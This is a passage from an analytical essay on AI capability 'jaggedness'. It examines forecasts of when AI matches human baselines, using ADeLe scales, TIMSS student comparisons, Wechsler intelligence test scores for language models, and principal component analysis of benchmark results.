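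This is not surprising, because human scores are missing for the tests where they matter most. The lab lists no human score for the Remote Labor Index or SWE-Bench Pro, so it had to infer people's agentic ability from other tests and from the assumed ranking of groups. It also has no scores from domain experts on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT. The forecast that AI will match experts at abstract puzzles in spring 2027 therefore compares AI with people who never took the main puzzle tests. It is also unclear who counts as an expert at abstract puzzles, since most of the lab's domain experts are biologists and chemists.

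The forecasts also assume that recent trends continue. The lab made them just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which matched people at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so the forecast dates for puzzles may already be too late.

### Passing thirteen-year-olds

The third Policy Lab analysis uses ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a scale whose levels don't depend on which AI models take the tests. It comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). An AI model rates every question in a large collection on 18 dimensions, following written descriptions of each level. The dimensions include logical reasoning, attention, several kinds of knowledge, and volume, which reflects how long a task would take a competent person.

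Levels run from 0 to 5 and above. In most fields of knowledge, level 1 is what children learn in elementary school, level 3 is high school and level 5 is graduate study. The collection has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, if the questions are no harder in any other respect. Adding a new model doesn't change other models' scores, unlike on the Epoch index.

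The Policy Lab plotted the scores of 21 language models by release date. To compare them with humans, it used 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, with the success rates of 13- and 14-year-olds. It then defined a hypothetical good student, at about the top 20% of the class, who answers a question correctly if at least a fifth of real students did, and incorrectly otherwise.

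The lab had enough data to place this student on seven of the ten groups of dimensions. AI passed the student on all seven between mid-2023 and mid-2024. The range of dates is therefore at most a year and the standard deviation at most half a year, much less than for generalists or experts in the four-ability study.

The invented student probably makes the spread look a little smaller than it should. Real students in the top fifth are better at some subjects than others, while this one fails at the same level of difficulty in every subject. Also, few questions test only one dimension, so a student or model that lacks the knowledge to answer one may lose marks for reasoning.

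The evidence for higher levels is less precise. The lab reports that models have had enough knowledge for most graduate-level questions since 2024 or 2025, and that at least one model has now passed level 5 on every dimension. But the collection has no questions rated above level 5, so it can't show how far ahead the best models are. It also left out Claude models, so some crossings may have happened earlier than it shows.

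The size of a level differs between ADeLe dimensions. The original scales were based on the assumption that each extra level means ten times fewer people can answer. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against human results and found that the factor was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, and close to 1 for comprehension. Going up two levels would then reduce the number of people who can answer by a factor of about 1,000 for volume, but only about 26 for knowledge. After adjusting for these differences, they found that AI was further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities, relative to people.

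That result supports the idea that AI is uneven even on tests made only of text, but the adjustment is shaky. Romero and colleagues wanted to compare AI with the world's population, which nobody has tested, so they had language models use the results of particular groups to estimate how everyone would do. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS they were off by 12 to 16 points and tracked the true results less closely than the subgroups' unadjusted scores did. The Policy Lab considered the world estimates too fragile to use and relied on the students' actual results.

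### Why a higher bar can widen the spread

AI passed schoolchildren on all the comparable dimensions within a year, but in the four-ability study, the dates when AI crosses the expert level in science and in puzzles are at least about three years apart. This is partly because AI improves at different speeds in different domains. If its ability in domain i rises by vᵢ levels a year, raising the human bar by k levels delays the crossing by k / vᵢ years, so the delay is longer where AI improves more slowly.

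Suppose AI starts at level 0 in both knowledge and puzzles, and gains two levels a year in knowledge and one in puzzles. It would reach level 1 after six months in knowledge and after a year in puzzles, a gap of six months. It would reach level 4 after two years in knowledge and four in puzzles, a gap of two years.

Expertise raises the human baseline more on some benchmarks than on others, though. A doctorate in chemistry makes someone much better at chemistry questions but no better at reading clocks. AI passed skilled non-experts on GPQA Diamond by 2023 and experts about a year later, but it still hasn't matched ordinary people on ClockBench. Using experts instead of non-experts as the baseline therefore shortens the gap between the parity dates for science and clock reading, because it delays only the science date.

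The spread of parity dates depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the level of human performance used for comparison. ADeLe's questions are all text, and none involve looking at pictures or operating a computer. Most 14-year-olds can read a clock and tell which way a flag is blowing. If the analysis had included tests of such skills, the spread of dates would have been wide even when comparing AI with schoolchildren.

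### An intelligence test with human norms

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of gap in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* by giving AI models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test. The test has norms for adults, so a score shows directly how a model compares with the population. Trained psychologists marked the answers.

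All six models, from the GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 families, scored at or above the 99th percentile on working memory, which covers tasks such as repeating strings of digits. Five of the six also did so on verbal comprehension, and the sixth was at the 82nd percentile. But on perceptual reasoning, which includes visual puzzles and spotting what is missing from a picture, five were below the first percentile, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was at the 10th.

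These results are detailed enough to calculate the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues, again with scores capped at 3 standard deviations from the human average. GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning, on a scale where people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. Its jaggedness is about 2.7, close to the maximum of 2.8 for three tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145, 145 and 81, which gives a jaggedness of about 2.0.

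The study therefore has human-normed scores by domain, but only for that one set of models. The average adult's score would be a suitable threshold for human-level performance, and by 2024 AI had passed it in two of the three domains. The third domain has no parity date, and the scores don't show whether AI has reached the threshold there since.

The models were already near the top of the human scale on verbal tasks, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built a harder set of tests to track later models. They gave it to successive Gemini and OpenAI models but not to people. The table shows the share of questions that three Gemini models got right.

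| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing scales, described in words | 46.2% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Balancing scales, shown in pictures | 30.8% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing visual patterns | 28.9% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise that models learned to solve the balancing problems much faster in words than in pictures, and suggest that this reflects a basic limit of how the models work. That was a fair reading of the earlier models, for which the gap grew from 15 to 20 points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of the 39 questions right in both versions, so the gap has closed on this test. (A harder test might reopen it, since neither version leaves much room for improvement.)

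They also describe the ability to organise what is in a picture as largely stagnant, but the number of missing objects the models found rose from 26 to 39 out of 49, or 80%. This is slower than the progress on balancing scales. Without human scores, there is no way to tell whether 80% is above or below the level of an ordinary adult. Giving current models the original intelligence test would probably be the easiest way to find out whether AI has become more even since 2024.

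### Whether abilities still rise together

If AI were becoming more uniform, a model that did well on one test should increasingly do well on the others. David Krakauer tested this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* with principal component analysis, a method psychologists use to study general intelligence in people. It finds the single weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variance between models. If the same models led on every test by the same margins, that combination would account for 100% of the variance.

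Krakauer applied it to four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) in four periods.

| Period | Number of models | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins when reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 arrived. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been following the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then began to specialise. This would be evidence against the claim that unevenness is disappearing.

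Four models are far too few to support the final figure of 64%, and Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible for it. For the previous period, which had seven models, Krakauer shuffled the scores at random so that any link between the benchmarks was due to chance. The shared variance still reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models, so the drop to 64% could reflect a real change or just the particular models in the sample.

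There is better evidence for a smaller fall. With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, the shared variance was 92% in the year to March 2024 and 77% in the following six months, with seven models in each period. Both figures are well above what chance would produce, but Krakauer did not directly test whether they differ from each other.

Shared variance is higher when models from all periods are pooled, staying above 90% throughout on the original four benchmarks. Much of this comes from progress over time, because later models do better than early ones on every benchmark. When Krakauer removed the time trend from the five-benchmark data, the shared variance for all 19 models fell from 90% to 77%. Abilities still mostly rise together after this correction, but less closely.

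Shared variance also depends on how models differ from one another, not on how they compare with people, so a weakness that all models have doesn't affect it. If every model were equally bad at household tasks, the shared variance could be 100% and AI would still be very uneven by human standards.

Specialisation could bring parity dates closer together. If one developer concentrates on mathematics and another on software, AI may pass people in both domains sooner, and at nearly the same time, even if no single model is good at both.
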